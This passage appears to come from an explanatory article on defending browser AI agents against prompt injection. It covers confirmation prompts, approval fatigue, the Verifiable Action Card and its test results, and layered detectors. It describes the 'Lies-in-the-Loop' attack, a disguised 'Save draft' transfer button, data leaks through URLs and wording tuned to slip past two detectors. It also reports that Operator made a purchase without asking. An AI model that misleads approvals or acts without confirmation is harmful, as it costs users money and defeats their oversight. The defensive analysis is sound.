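Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Ordinary code checks the list of sensitive sites, so hostile text can't prevent the request to open one from appearing. Confirmation is less certain for purchases, payments and messages, because Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before them. OpenAI's Operator was also supposed to ask before buying anything, but it bought eggs without asking.

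OpenAI advises users to check each confirmation carefully and to give the agent specific tasks rather than broad ones such as dealing with all their email. It also recommends logged-out mode when a task doesn't need an account. Logged-out mode is the most dependable of the three because it doesn't require the user to notice anything.

People who keep approving harmless requests may stop reading them. In tests, SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task, so someone who ran ten such tasks a day would see about 18 requests, nearly all for actions they wanted. Irshad and colleagues cite decades of research showing that security warnings fail when people get used to them or misunderstand them, and work better when they are clear, specific and accurate. That research mostly concerns warnings about a person's own browsing, whereas an agent's user may not have seen the page at all, which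 probably makes a bad request harder to recognise. The tests of SPIDES and the Verifiable Action Card didn't use real people, so they can't show how often users would approve an attack.

### Showing what the action will do

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong action if the request is misleading. In an attack known as "Lies-in-the-Loop", the attacker fills the request with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view or gets the agent to write a false summary. Irshad and colleagues express the problem in terms of the description *σ* that the user sees. In an ordinary request,

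*σ* = *f*(*ℓ*, *m*),

where *ℓ* is a label from the page and *m* is text from the model. An attacker can influence both. The Verifiable Action Card instead uses

*σ* = *g*(*θ*(*a*), *I*),

where *θ*(*a*) is what action *a* will actually do, including its destination, recipient and amount, and *I* is the instruction that the user typed.

Before a consequential click, the harness reads details such as the recipient and amount from the button and the surrounding form, including hidden fields. It displays them on a card in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter, with "Deny" as the default choice. The card shows a warning if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information. After the user approves, the harness checks the outgoing request and cancels it if the recipient or amount has changed.

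One test page has a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to the attacker. An ordinary request would ask the user to approve "Save draft", while the card shows a transfer, with the attacker's address and the amount.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card with 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on pages they had built. A server recorded what the agent submitted, so the results didn't depend on the agent's account. The results below cover 293 runs across five models.

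| Approval method | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 78% | 80% |
| Request based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The card needs no extra model calls. It also blocked every attack when the researchers stopped marking page text as untrusted for the planner, which suggests that the harness provides the protection. However, two of the five models accounted for 248 of the runs and one for only seven, so there is less evidence that the card works equally well with any model than the number of models suggests.

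A program stood in for the user and decided which actions to approve. With the card, it denied every action that carried a warning, but with the ordinary request it denied only actions whose visible description included something alarming that the task didn't call for. The 0% therefore shows that the harness flagged or cancelled every attack that reached it, but not that people would heed the warnings. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the two methods to the card's more accurate description, but the card also adds a warning, so the test can't separate the two effects.

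The warning rules would also cause problems in the shop example. If the user sets a limit of $100 and the agent finds headphones for $89, the legitimate order gets a warning because the user never mentioned $89. The test recorded no wrongly blocked tasks, but none of its legitimate tasks needed a recipient or amount that the user hadn't supplied. A password change during the same order might get no warning, because the form has no recipient or amount and the user asked for a purchase. The card would still show the action, but the simulated user would approve it.

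The harness can also miss an action completely. Under the published rules, a click counts as consequential only if the button submits something or belongs to a form that sends data, but many modern sites send data through scripts without such a form. Irshad and colleagues also acknowledge that the card doesn't stop leaks through the web addresses an agent opens, which is how many of the demonstrated thefts worked. Checking the web request itself, as *ceLLMate* does, would cover both cases if the harness could identify what each request does.

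### How much to rely on these layers

These layers are easiest to justify where fixed rules can do little. For example, if the agent drafts a reply to a discussion, a reviewer or the user might notice an access token in the draft.

Adding layers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If a detector for incoming content and one for outgoing actions each miss 5% of attacks, and their errors are unrelated, only one attack in 400 gets past both. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that an attack must defeat both parts of auto mode independently. But an attacker can search for wording that hides the instruction from the first detector and leads to an action the second classifies as harmless. Zenity Labs did something like this with Atlas, finding ways past four protections that all depended on a model's interpretation.

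A user's approval is harder to defeat by the same method, because wording tuned to mislead a model may not mislead a person, and the user knows what they intended. But users have limited attention, so the harness should ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo, and should use site and action limits to block actions that the task never needs.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the agent can reach. For an agent that reads public pages in a separate browser with no accounts, a detector that misses one attack in a hundred may be good enough, since there is little to steal. The same detector would not justify letting an agent operate a logged-in bank account, where one successful attack could cost the user their savings.
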